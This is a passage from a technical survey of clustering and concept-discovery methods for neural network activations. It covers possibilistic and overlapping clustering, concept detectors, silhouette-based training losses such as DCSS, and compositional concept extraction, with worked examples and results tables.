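tₖ = 1 / (1 + dₖ²/ηₖ),

where √ηₖ is the distance at which the score falls to one half. The table compares it with the other methods, using a half-score distance of 3. Each cell gives the score for dogs, then for bicycles. The activations at 9 and 10 mirror those at 1 and 0.

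| Activation | Fuzzy c-means (m = 2) | Gaussian mixture (σ = 1) | DEC (α = 1) | Possibilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997, 0.003 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.986, 0.014 | 0.973, 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.997, 0.003 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.983, 0.017 | 0.973, 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.308, 0.308 |
| Far outlier | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.001 |

Only the possibilistic scores separate the outlier from the activation at 5. In possibilistic clustering, outliers also have almost no influence on the centroids. *Possibilistic Fuzzy Local Information C-Means for Sonar Image Segmentation* (2017) uses this to keep noise and unusual objects from distorting its description of the sea floor.

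The researcher turns the scores into labels by choosing a threshold, and the labels depend on that choice. With a threshold of 0.5, the activation at 5 belongs to no cluster, while at 0.3 it belongs to both. At 0.1, the activation at 1 also counts as a bicycle. The labels also depend on the half-score distance. If it were 5 instead of 3, the activation at 5 would score 0.55 for each cluster and pass the threshold of 0.5. *A Novel Adaptive Possibilistic Clustering Algorithm* (2014) identifies this as a drawback of the method, since every cluster needs a good estimate of its own scale.

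Independent scores also make the clustering less stable. In fuzzy c-means, each activation's memberships must sum to one, which helps keep the centroids apart. Without this constraint, two centroids can settle on the same group. *A New Validity Index for Fuzzy-Possibilistic C-Means Clustering* (2020) describes Pal and Bezdek's remedy, which computes both memberships, to keep the clusters distinct, and typicalities, to limit the effect of noise.

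### Soft membership in curved clusters

All the formulas so far use the distance to a single centre, which works badly for long or curved clusters. The centre of a crescent, for example, lies outside the crescent. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows a concept to have any shape. Its method, NLMCD, compresses activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and then computes soft memberships in three steps.

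1. The method represents each cluster by several exemplars, the points in its densest parts. An activation's distance score Dₖ is one divided by its distance to the nearest exemplar of cluster k, scaled so that the scores for all clusters sum to one.
2. A second score, Oₖ, measures how dense the cluster still is where the activation would join it. It runs from 0, at the density where the cluster first appears, to 1 at its densest. The method combines the scores as Mₖ = Dₖ^½ · Oₖ², which gives density more influence than distance, and again scales the results to sum to one.
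3. Finally, the method multiplies these memberships by the estimated probability that the activation belongs to any cluster at all. This is λ/λ_max, where λ is the density at which the activation would join its nearest cluster and λ_max is that cluster's highest density.

The memberships can sum to less than one because of the third step. If an activation is equally close to two clusters but joins them only at a tenth of the highest density, its membership in each is 0.05. NLMCD can therefore represent an activation that belongs to neither cluster. But the sum never exceeds one, so an activation that fully belongs to two concepts can't score close to 1 for both.

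Vielhaben and colleagues used NLMCD to compare four vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. All four had the same architecture but different training:

- a supervised model learned to predict ImageNet's labels;
- CLIP learned to match images with text;
- DINO learned to give altered copies of an image consistent representations;
- MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images.

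The researchers took one patch activation, averaged over 4 × 4 neighbouring patches, from each image in a quarter of ImageNet's training set, for a total of 315,770 activations. To compare two layers, they checked whether pairs of patches with similar memberships in one layer also had similar memberships in the other.

In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the concepts changed gradually across layers, with a break around the middle of the network. In the supervised model, they changed abruptly between the ninth and tenth of 12 layers, where clusters began to follow the class labels. By layer 11, CLIP, DINO and MAE placed related concepts near each other. Their dog concepts formed a distinct region, and DINO and MAE also grouped human body parts such as necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised model's concepts were less organised. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that models trained with more supervision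 show less semantic structure, and suggest that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar classes apart.

This conclusion is based partly on inspecting two-dimensional maps, and the clustering is least reliable in the layers where the difference appears. From layer 8 onwards, UMAP preserved distances in the supervised model much less accurately, and results varied more between runs. Some of the apparent disorder could therefore come from UMAP's compression of the data.

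Some evidence suggests that the flexible shapes help. Neighbouring layers of a network should resemble each other more than distant ones, so Vielhaben and colleagues measured how often this held with each method. For patches, NLMCD scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on the four models and k-means between 0.81 and 1.00, a difference of at most one layer per model. The gap was larger for the special token that collects information about the whole image, where NLMCD scored 0.75 to 1.00 and k-means 0.50 to 0.91.

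HDBSCAN again left many activations out. Vielhaben and colleagues call the noise rates "rather high", though they fell in later layers. They suspect they had too few samples to fill in the sparse regions, and they couldn't add many more because of the computation required. More data may not be enough, since Tuononen and colleagues found that the share of unclustered samples in their radio network grew with the amount of data. Soft memberships don't solve this problem, because they replace the label "noise" with low scores for every cluster. We can tell from those scores how poorly an activation fits the clusters, but not what it represents.

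### Letting clusters overlap

Overlapping k-means, introduced by Cleuziou, assigns each activation to a set of clusters and needs no threshold. *Overlapping clustering based on kernel similarity metric* (2012) stresses the difference from fuzzy clustering: an object really belongs to several clusters, instead of having a share in each. *Classification Recouvrante Basée sur les Méthodes à Noyau* (2012) gives the quantity to minimise as

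Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄ᵢ‖²,

where x̄ᵢ is the average of the centroids of all clusters to which activation i belongs.

Assigning the activation at 5 to either cluster alone gives a squared error of 4.5² = 20.25. Assigning it to both gives an error of zero, because the average of the centroids, 0.5 and 9.5, is 5, so the method chooses both. With these centroids, it does the same for everything between 2.75 and 7.25, as if there were a third centroid at 5. It also assigns the far outlier to both clusters, since the average of the two centroids is slightly closer to it than either centroid is.

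Overlapping k-means assigns the midpoint to both clusters, while a Gaussian mixture treats it as belonging to one cluster or the other, with a probability for each. The activation is the same, so the difference comes from the methods' assumptions.

Another version, NEO-K-Means, can leave outliers unassigned. *Fast Multiplier Methods to Optimize Non-exhaustive, Overlapping Clustering* (2016) aims to speed it up. The method has one parameter for the amount of overlap, α, and one for the number of unassigned points, β. For n activations, it makes (1 + α)n assignments in total and may leave up to βn activations without a cluster. With the five activations, the outlier and the same centroids, α = 0 and β = 1/6 give the desired result. The method makes six assignments, giving the activation at 5 two clusters and the outlier none. With α = 1/6, it has to make a seventh, so it also assigns either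 the activation at 1 to the bicycle cluster or the one at 9 to the dog cluster. The researcher therefore needs to know roughly how much overlap to expect before clustering, even though the clustering is often meant to find that out.

### One detector per concept

Distance to a centroid may be the wrong measure if a network combines concepts by adding their vectors. Suppose the centroid for dogs is at (1, 0) and the centroid for bicycles is at (0, 1). A photograph of both then lies at (1, 1), an ambiguous image that could show either one lies at (0.5, 0.5), and an image of neither lies at (0, 0). The points for "both" and "neither" are each one unit from both centroids, so no formula that uses only these distances can tell them apart.

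A detector that reads one direction can. It computes

yₖ = σ(wₖ·x − bₖ),

where wₖ is the direction for concept k, bₖ a threshold and σ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With w = (10, 0) and b = 5, the dog detector gives 0.99 for "both", 0.5 for "either" and 0.01 for "neither". The bicycle detector, with w = (0, 10), gives the same scores. These are the distinctions that shares can't make, but they depend on the network adding its concepts in this way. A detector also ignores all directions except its own, so an outlier far away in a third dimension would get the same scores as an ordinary photograph.

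In *EDUCE*, Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) built such detectors into a text classifier. For each of ten concepts, the model selects an excerpt of three to ten words, averages the words' vectors and uses a sigmoid to decide whether the concept is present. It makes each decision independently, then predicts the class from the ten yes-or-no results alone. In one of their examples, a business article contains "retail sales bounced back", which activates a concept for the economy, and "the government said", which activates one for politics.

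Nobody labels the concepts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer train a second classifier along with the model to recognise which concept each excerpt came from. This pushes the excerpts for a concept to resemble each other and to differ from those for other concepts. Afterwards, they tested the excerpts with a newly trained classifier:

| | Accuracy on news topics | Concepts recognised from excerpts |
|---|---|---|
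| EDUCE | 87.5% | 78% |
| Without the concept loss | 88.2% | 31% |
| With a penalty on the number of concepts instead | 86.3% | 56% |
| Ordinary network reading the full text | 92.1% | – |

The model with separate concepts was 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. On a second collection, of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the gap was 1.8 points. The concept loss itself accounts for only 0.7 and 0.4 points of these gaps, respectively. EDUCE's good results in the last column are unsurprising, because its training rewards nearly the same thing that column measures. A better test used beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, smell, palate and taste. For one concept, 97% of the selected words were about appearance, and for another, 92% were about smell. But a third was split between smell (56%) and taste (41%), and some matched no aspect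 well.

EDUCE uses its concepts by construction, since its prediction depends on nothing else. It can't show which concepts an existing network has learned.

### Detectors for a trained network

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn similar detectors for networks that are already trained. They work with activations from the last convolutional layer, one for each patch of an image, and learn the directions and thresholds without labels. Two of the losses shape the scores. For a patch with scores y₁ to y_K, let qₖ = yₖ/Σⱼ yⱼ. Training reduces

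−Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ and −Σₖ qₖ log₂ yₖ.

The first loss is the entropy of the shares. It is zero if only one detector responds and one bit if two respond equally, so it favours few labels per patch. The second loss pushes the scores of the responding detectors towards 1. Both losses assume that a patch typically shows a few definite things. This is reasonable for small patches, but the losses discourage multiple labels and scores near one half, the two results that matter for ambiguous inputs. Other losses keep detectors from responding to nearly everything or almost nothing.

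Another loss connects the detectors to the network's decisions. It shifts an image's activations to a point where every detector is at its decision boundary, and is lowest when the network's prediction there is as uncertain as possible. Each detector has a direction used to read its concept from an activation. The method also learns a second direction for each concept, which estimates how the network encodes the concept in the activation and is the one to use when adding or removing it.

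Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their detectors with two standard ways of finding directions, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes activations as sums of parts. To evaluate a detector, they matched it to the human label that it fitted best in a collection of annotated images. These are the results for 448 detectors on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, using the variant of their method that was easiest to interpret:

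| | Their method | NMF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with at least one label | 86% | 51% | 75% |
| Labels per patch | 1.32 | 1.79 | 8.89 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average precision | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of the patches a detector flags that show its concept, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, as does the number of labels per patch. NMF doesn't learn thresholds, so the researchers let each of its detectors flag the top 0.5% of patches, and its 1.79 labels per patch partly reflect that choice. A fixed percentage also treats every concept as equally common, although far more patches show sky than zebras. Average precision is a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds, and their method still scores highest on it.

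The concepts that were easier to name had a weaker or less consistent effect on this network. Doumanoglou and colleagues added each concept to the activations and scored how strongly and consistently this raised or lowered the probability of each class, from 0 for no consistent effect to 1. The easier-to-name concepts scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.69 for NMF and 0.73 for PCA. On two other networks, EfficientNet and Inception-V3, the methods' average scores differed by at most 0.02.

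With a recall of 0.22, the detectors miss about 78% of the patches that carry their label, so a patch that they don't label "tree" may still show a tree. Lowering the thresholds would find more of the missed patches but also add more false labels. It may also be the wrong fix, because the label can be broader than the concept. For example, a palm tree detector matched to the label "tree" would be right to ignore most trees, and lowering its threshold until it found them would make it a poor detector of palms.

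## What is the silhouette score, and how does it become a training loss?

K-means returns K clusters whether or not the data contain any. The silhouette score is a common check on the result, and several of the studies above used it to choose the number of clusters. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to raise the score, so that training makes the clusters compact and well separated.

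### Rousseeuw's score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, gave every point i a score that compares two distances. The distance a(i) is the mean distance from the point to the other members of its own cluster. For b(i), one computes the mean distance from the point to each of the other clusters and takes the smallest. The score is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}.

A point's score is close to 1 if the point is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 if its own cluster and the nearest other cluster are equally near, and close to −1 if the point is much nearer to another cluster. A point that is alone in its cluster has no a(i), so Rousseeuw gives it a score of 0, a choice he calls arbitrary. The score of a clustering is the mean of its points' scores.

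Take the activations at 0 and 1 (dogs) and at 9 and 10 (bicycles) from the previous section. For the activation at 0, a is 1 and b is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5, so s = 8.5/9.5 = 0.89. For the one at 1, b is 8.5 and s is 0.88. The other two mirror them, and the mean is 0.89. Adding the activation at 5 to the dog cluster gives:

| Activation | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 0.71 |
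| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |

The mean falls to 0.62. The new activation scores 0. It also lowers the other four scores because it widens the dog cluster and brings that cluster closer to the bicycles. The mean is also 0.62 if the new activation gets its own cluster.

A score near zero can't distinguish an activation between two clusters from one that resembles neither. Rousseeuw grouped twelve countries into two clusters, using Belgian political science students' ratings of how different each pair was. India scored −0.04 in a cluster with China, Cuba, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Rousseeuw describes it as an intermediate case that lies far from both clusters. The outlier in the previous section, 100 units above the line, would score 0.

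The score can help in choosing the number of clusters because having too few or too many lowers it. With too few, distinct groups end up together, which raises a. With too many, a natural group is split into parts that lie close to each other, which lowers b. On a standard example of 75 points in four visible groups, Rousseeuw tried every number of clusters from 2 to 75 and got the highest mean score with four.

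### Why gradient descent can't use it directly

Rousseeuw remarked that one could also look for the clustering with the highest score. Batool and Hennig studied two algorithms for this in *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (2021). Training a network this way is harder because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would change the loss, and a tiny change usually leaves every hard label unchanged.

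In the example with four activations, the score is 0.89 for any border between 1 and 9. If the border moves just below 1, the activation at 1 joins the bicycles and the score drops to 0.03. The score is flat on both sides of the jump, so training has no slope to use for moving the border. The distances don't cause this problem, because the score changes smoothly as the activations move if the labels are fixed.

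In *Clustering with Neural Network and Index*, Liu (2022) trains a network to improve the silhouette score without using gradients. The algorithm changes one weight at random, recomputes the score, and keeps the change only if the score improves. This was enough for small networks and simple two-dimensional data. For two harder two-dimensional datasets, Liu used a network with 14,010 weights and a search that sometimes accepts worse solutions to avoid getting stuck. That search took millions of steps, so the approach is unlikely to work for networks with millions of weights.

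### The fuzzy silhouette

The alternative is to replace the labels with degrees of membership. *Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation* (Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, 1989) had already used memberships to measure how closely an object is linked to its main cluster and to the neighbouring one.

The best-known version comes from Campello and Hruschka (2006), in *A fuzzy extension of the silhouette width criterion for cluster analysis*. It assigns each point to the cluster with its highest membership, computes the ordinary score s(i), and then takes a weighted mean:

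Σᵢ (uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₂)^α s(i) / Σᵢ (uᵢ₁ − uᵢ₂)^α,

where uᵢ₁ and uᵢ₂ are the point's largest and second-largest memberships. The exponent α controls how much the weights matter. As Cebeci, in *si*, the manual page of a function for the statistics language R, points out, the result approaches the ordinary silhouette as α approaches zero.

The memberships affect only how much each point counts. If the activation at 5 has memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, its weight is zero. If the other four belong entirely to their own clusters, the score rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

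Campello and Hruschka wanted a measure that would find dense regions even when clusters overlap, so it makes sense that theirs discounts the points between clusters. On six datasets, their measure performed as well as or better than five others. It would have two weaknesses as a training loss. It still depends on hard labels, and a network could improve its score by making badly placed activations ambiguous, so that they no longer count.

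### The soft silhouette

Vardakas, Papakostas and Likas (2024), in *Deep Clustering Using the Soft Silhouette Score*, put the memberships into the distances themselves. Let Pₖ(xᵢ) be the probability that activation i belongs to cluster k, with the probabilities for each activation summing to one. The distance from activation i to cluster k is a weighted mean over all the activations:

aₖ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ Pₖ(xⱼ) d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ_{j≠i} Pₖ(xⱼ).

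An activation that belongs to the cluster with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.1. The distance to the nearest other cluster is

bₖ(xᵢ) = min_{l≠k} aₗ(xᵢ).

Next comes a separate score for each cluster, which is the silhouette score that the activation would have if it belonged to that cluster:

sₖ(xᵢ) = (bₖ(xᵢ) − aₖ(xᵢ)) / max{aₖ(xᵢ), bₖ(xᵢ)}.

The soft silhouette of the activation is the average of these scores, weighted by its own memberships, and Sf is the mean over all N activations:

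sf(xᵢ) = Σₖ Pₖ(xᵢ) sₖ(xᵢ), Sf = (1/N) Σᵢ sf(xᵢ).

If every membership is 0 or 1, Sf equals Rousseeuw's score, except that a cluster with a single member leads to a division by zero. When memberships can vary continuously, a small change in one produces a small change in Sf. The minimum and maximum have kinks where two distances are equal, but gradient descent usually works despite them. Since Sf is never above 1, Vardakas and colleagues use 1 − Sf as the loss, which ranges from 0 for perfect separation to 2.

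Suppose again that the activation at 5 belongs half to each cluster and each of the other four belongs entirely to its own cluster. For the activation at 0, the distance to the dogs is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 5)/1.5 = 2.33 and the distance to the bicycles is (9 + 10 + 0.5 × 5)/2.5 = 8.6, which gives a score of 0.73. The activation at 1 scores 0.74. By symmetry, the activations at 10 and 9 also score 0.73 and 0.74. The activation at 5 scores 0, so the mean score of the five activations is 0.59.

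This score is lower than the 0.62 for putting the activation at 5 entirely in one cluster, so assigning it to one cluster gives a better loss even though neither cluster is closer. With two clusters, s₂ is always −s₁, so the soft silhouette of an activation simplifies to (2P₁ − 1)s₁. An activation with equal memberships, as an ambiguous input might have, therefore scores 0 wherever it lies.

### DCSS

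Vardakas and colleagues built the loss into a clustering method called DCSS (Deep Clustering using Soft Silhouette). Like DEC in the previous section, it starts from an autoencoder, which turns each input x into a short vector z and reconstructs the input from z as x̂. A clustering network computes the memberships from z. It has one unit per cluster, and each unit's response depends on how close z is to that unit's centre. A softmax then turns the responses into memberships that sum to one. The soft silhouette uses straight-line distances between the vectors z.

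Training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ₁ (1 − Sf) − λ₂ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ Pₖ(xᵢ) log Pₖ(xᵢ),

with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01. The first and last terms are there to rule out useless solutions.

The first term, the reconstruction error, keeps z informative about the input. Without it, the encoder could send the inputs to K distant points at random and get a perfect silhouette score. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor can bring the k-means loss close to zero, but it leaves the silhouette score unchanged.

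The last term is the entropy of the memberships. Vardakas and colleagues added it because, during training, the clustering network gave many inputs the same membership, 1/K, in every cluster. If it does this for all inputs, the clusters become identical, so a equals b and every score is 0. This is far from the best score, but better than the negative score of an input in the wrong cluster. As in Doumanoglou and colleagues' detectors, the entropy term penalizes equal memberships. Like the silhouette term, it favors a single cluster per input.

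The encoder and decoder first train alone, using only the reconstruction error. K-means then clusters the vectors z to supply the clustering network's starting centres. All three parts then train together for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 256 inputs. DCSS uses soft memberships to make the training possible, but its final clustering is hard, with each input assigned only to the cluster where its membership is highest.

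To test whether DCSS can recover hidden clusters, Vardakas and colleagues generated four groups of 2,500 points in a plane and passed them through a nonlinear function that turned each point into 100 numbers. PCA and six other methods with no clustering loss failed to show the groups. DEC recovered three. DCN, which adds the k-means loss to an autoencoder, found all four but barely separated two of them. IDEC, which is DEC with the decoder kept during training, also found all four. DCSS left wide gaps between all the groups, but its loss is lower when clusters are farther apart, so the width of the gaps is weak evidence of how far apart the original groups were.

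The main comparison covered this synthetic dataset and eight others, each with 5,000 to 70,000 items. Five contained images of handwritten digits or letters. The rest contained pen strokes, smartphone sensor readings during activities such as walking and sitting, and artificial waveforms. Every method received the true number of classes. The table gives the normalised mutual information between clusters and classes, which is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The figures are averages of ten runs, except those for plain k-means.

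| Dataset | K-means | Autoencoder, then k-means | DCN | DEC | IDEC | DCSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, balanced set | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Digits, larger set | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Letters A–J | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Letters K–T | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Letters U–Z | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
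| Phone sensors | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Pen strokes | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Waveforms | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic groups | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

DCSS scored highest on all nine datasets, beating the next best method by 0.02 to 0.06. On five of them, the lead is no larger than the standard deviation between DCSS's own runs. But averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs, and the lead appears on every dataset, so it is probably real but small. Most of the improvement over plain k-means on the images comes from the autoencoder.

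It is less clear whether the silhouette caused the improvement. DCSS also differs from DEC in its entropy term and clustering network, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from that of the silhouette. Vardakas and colleagues argue that the older losses only make clusters compact, while theirs also moves them apart. This is true of DCN but not of DEC. DEC's memberships sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, and its training also pushes points away from the centres of clusters they are leaving.

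DCSS also has a different aim from interpretability work. It trains its own encoder to produce clusters, and Vardakas and colleagues judged the clusters by how well they matched known classes. They didn't examine the concepts in an already trained network.

### Simulation images

*SENSE* (Gadirov, Manuel and Frey, 2025) used the soft silhouette to make maps of two collections of images from scientific simulations, one of channels in soil and the other of a drop hitting a liquid film. People had labelled only a small part of each collection by type of behaviour, such as 7,200 of the 135,000 drop images. An image classifier trained on these examples labelled some of the others, and the autoencoder's silhouette loss used those labels instead of clusters the autoencoder had found.

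On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the silhouette loss fell for both training and test images. On the simulations, it fell for the training images but stayed high for the test images, so the network had overfit. Standard remedies, including dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't solve the problem. The drop images formed groups on the map, but no class made up a majority of any group.

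Gadirov and colleagues then used UMAP to reduce the hand-labelled images to two dimensions and measured their ordinary silhouette score. On the soil images, the best score was 0.28 with the silhouette loss and 0.26 without it. They describe the improvements as marginal but consistent. This roughly fits the soil results, where the silhouette loss raised the score in 9 of the 13 settings in their tables. On the drop images, it raised the score in 2 of 15 settings and lowered it in 10, and every score was negative. These results are especially weak because the network had trained on nearly the same measure. The scores also measure only how well the labelled classes separate on a map, not whether the clusters are easier to interpret.

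### A silhouette loss for classifiers

Todescato and Carbonera (2026), in *Silhouette Loss*, added a silhouette term to the training of ordinary image classifiers. They call it Soft Silhouette Loss, but it contains no soft memberships. Each image belongs to the class on its label, so a(i) is its mean distance to other images of its class, and the problem of discrete cluster labels doesn't arise. "Soft" refers to smooth replacements for the minimum and maximum. If d_c is the image's mean distance to class c, for example, then

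b(i) = −τ log Σ_c exp(−d_c/τ),

where the sum covers all the other classes in the batch. As τ approaches zero, this approaches the smallest distance. For larger τ, it depends on how many classes there are: with 100 other classes at the same distance d, it gives d − 4.6τ instead of d.

Todescato and Carbonera trained the same network, EfficientNet-B0, on seven collections of photographs. The standard loss, cross-entropy, falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. They also tried adding a contrastive loss, which uses two altered copies of each image and pulls images from the same class together while pushing images from different classes apart. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

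| Dataset | Cross-entropy | With silhouette | With contrastive | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.8 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Aircraft | 17.8 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| Flowers | 19.6 | 26.6 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| Cars | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 36.71 | 37.92 | 37.85 | 39.08 |

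Average accuracy rose from 36.71% with cross-entropy to 39.08% with the contrastive loss and silhouette term added. The contrastive loss alone added 1.14 points, and the silhouette term added another 1.23. About three quarters of that 1.23 came from the flowers dataset. On the other six datasets, adding the silhouette term to the contrastive version raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, but lowered it on two of them. Without the contrastive loss, the silhouette term also helped mostly on flowers, adding 7 points there and an average of 0.25 elsewhere.

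The paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Accuracy is also very low on some of the collections, and a loss term that helps a network with 20% accuracy may do little for a more accurate one. Accuracy doesn't show whether a network's activations contain concepts that people can recognise, because a classifier could become more accurate by packing each class's activations more tightly and losing the finer distinctions within the class.

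### Distances within a batch

The silhouette score uses the distance between every pair of activations. For 70,000 images, that is about 2.4 billion pairs, and the distances change at each training step. All three groups therefore computed the loss within small batches, since a batch of 256 has only 32,640 pairs. In a network that already uses a contrastive loss, the silhouette loss adds little computation because both losses can use the same table of similarities. Gadirov and colleagues used batches of 128, the most that reliably fit in their graphics memory.

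A batch gives only a rough estimate of the score, and the estimate gets worse as the number of clusters grows. With ten clusters of equal size, a batch of 256 contains about 26 members of each. With 400 clusters, as in Yu and colleagues' codebook for language models, most clusters would have one member in the batch or none. Todescato and Carbonera made sure that each batch contained several images from the same class, but that requires labels. Without labels, the batch needs to be larger, and ten members per cluster would require 4,000 activations and about 8 million pairs.

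### Which clusters the score prefers

Rousseeuw noted that a score based on average distances works best for compact, roughly round clusters. It can strongly favour such clusters over other shapes. For example, in two parallel rows of ten points, with neighbours 1 apart and the rows 2 apart, treating each row as a cluster gives a mean score of 0.11. Putting half of each row in each cluster, by cutting across the middle of both, gives 0.50. A network trained on the score would either cut the rows in half or reshape them into compact clusters.

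Liu got around this by basing the silhouette score on a different distance, called "min-max-jump" distance. Many routes connect two points by jumping from point to point, and the distance is the length of the longest jump on the route that keeps its longest jump shortest. The two rows would then be good candidates for clusters, since no jump within a row is longer than 1. With this distance, Liu's network separated two interlocking crescents and two nested circles. But a few stray points between two clusters can make the clusters appear close, because they break the gap into shorter jumps.

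The silhouette score depends on how distance is measured. According to R-universe's *Getting started with Silhouette*, a guide to an R package, squaring all the distances changes a score of s to s(2 − s), so 0.5 becomes 0.75 although no point has moved. This is exact when the score uses distances to cluster centres, as the package allows. Todescato and Carbonera measure distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. For vectors of length one, this is half the squared straight-line distance, so their scores will tend to be higher than those of Vardakas and colleagues for the same arrangement of points.

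The mean can also be high when the clustering has only separated one outlier from the other points. Rousseeuw describes seven identical points and one distant outlier. With two clusters, the seven points each score 1 and the outlier scores 0 by convention, so the mean is 0.88, almost the same as for the two dogs and two bicycles.

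## Does training with a silhouette loss give better concepts?

A higher silhouette score means tighter, better separated clusters, but people may not be able to name those clusters, and the clusters may not match anything the network has learned. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly than the studies in the previous section. Its method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), uses a silhouette loss to find concepts in a trained network without changing its weights, and it can give one input several labels.

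### Concepts that add up

Stein and colleagues want concept vectors to add up as the concepts combine. For suitable positive weights w₁ and w₂, the vectors should satisfy

v(red sphere) = w₁ v(red) + w₂ v(sphere).

They group concepts into attributes, such as colour and shape. An object can have at most one concept from each attribute, so it can be red and a sphere, but not red and green.

To test whether real activations have this structure, they averaged the activations of all images with a given label, such as "red", and subtracted the overall mean. The colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to the shape vectors, but not to each other. Colour vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other when the colours are equally common, because they then sum to zero.

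The paper also proves that concepts from different attributes will be nearly perpendicular if the vector for each combination is an independent random draw. But with three colours and three shapes, the colour and shape vectors would then explain only about half of the variation among the nine combinations. The proof therefore doesn't show that a network represents a red sphere as red plus sphere, so this has to be measured.

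### One attribute at a time

CCE looks for one attribute in each pass. Let Z be a table with one activation per row, and let P be a projection onto a subspace with only a few dimensions.

1. K-means sorts the projected activations, ZP, into K clusters by angle.
2. With these clusters fixed, a gradient step adjusts P to raise their silhouette score.
3. The method alternates between these two steps until the result settles. The K centroids are the concepts of one attribute.
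4. It removes the subspace from the activations, replacing Z with Z − ZPPᵀ, and starts the next pass.

The labels stay fixed during the gradient step, so the silhouette score changes smoothly and the method needs no soft memberships.

Raising the silhouette score alone led to overfitting. Stein and colleagues therefore added a second term, so that the full objective, with L for the cluster labels, is

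Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ).

Here Cₖ is a centroid in the subspace, CₖPᵀ is that centroid mapped back to the original space, and Ĉₖ is the mean of the cluster's original activations. The term rewards subspaces whose centroids point in the same direction as the original means.

The coloured shapes from earlier show why separate subspaces help. Colour moved the activations 3 units left or right, and shape moved them 1 unit up or down. With many inputs at each corner of the rectangle, splitting them by colour gives a silhouette score of 0.84 and splitting them by shape gives 0.28. If P keeps only the horizontal direction, the colour score rises to 1. After CCE removes that direction, only the vertical one remains, and the shape score also rises to 1. The silhouette score ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that shape moves the activations less.

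Each input gets one label per pass, so a red circle can be "red" in the first pass and "circle" in the second. CCE therefore doesn't need a cluster for every combination.

### What CCE found

Stein and colleagues first used three small datasets with known answers:

- 1,001 artificial images of single objects from a collection called CLEVR, in three colours and three shapes;
- 261 photographs of birds, in three colours and three sizes;
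- 1,125 true or false statements about animals, companies or inventions.

The image activations came from CLIP, and the statement activations came from Llama-2 13B Chat, a language model. The table compares CCE with PCA, k-means, random vectors and dictionary learning, which rebuilds activations from a few directions, much like a sparse autoencoder. The first three columns show how well the scores for single concepts predicted combinations such as "red sphere" (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect). The last three show the cosine similarity between the discovered vectors and the labelled means.

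| | Combinations: objects | Birds | Statements | Similarity: objects | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled means | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| CCE | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PCA | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| K-means | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Random vectors | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

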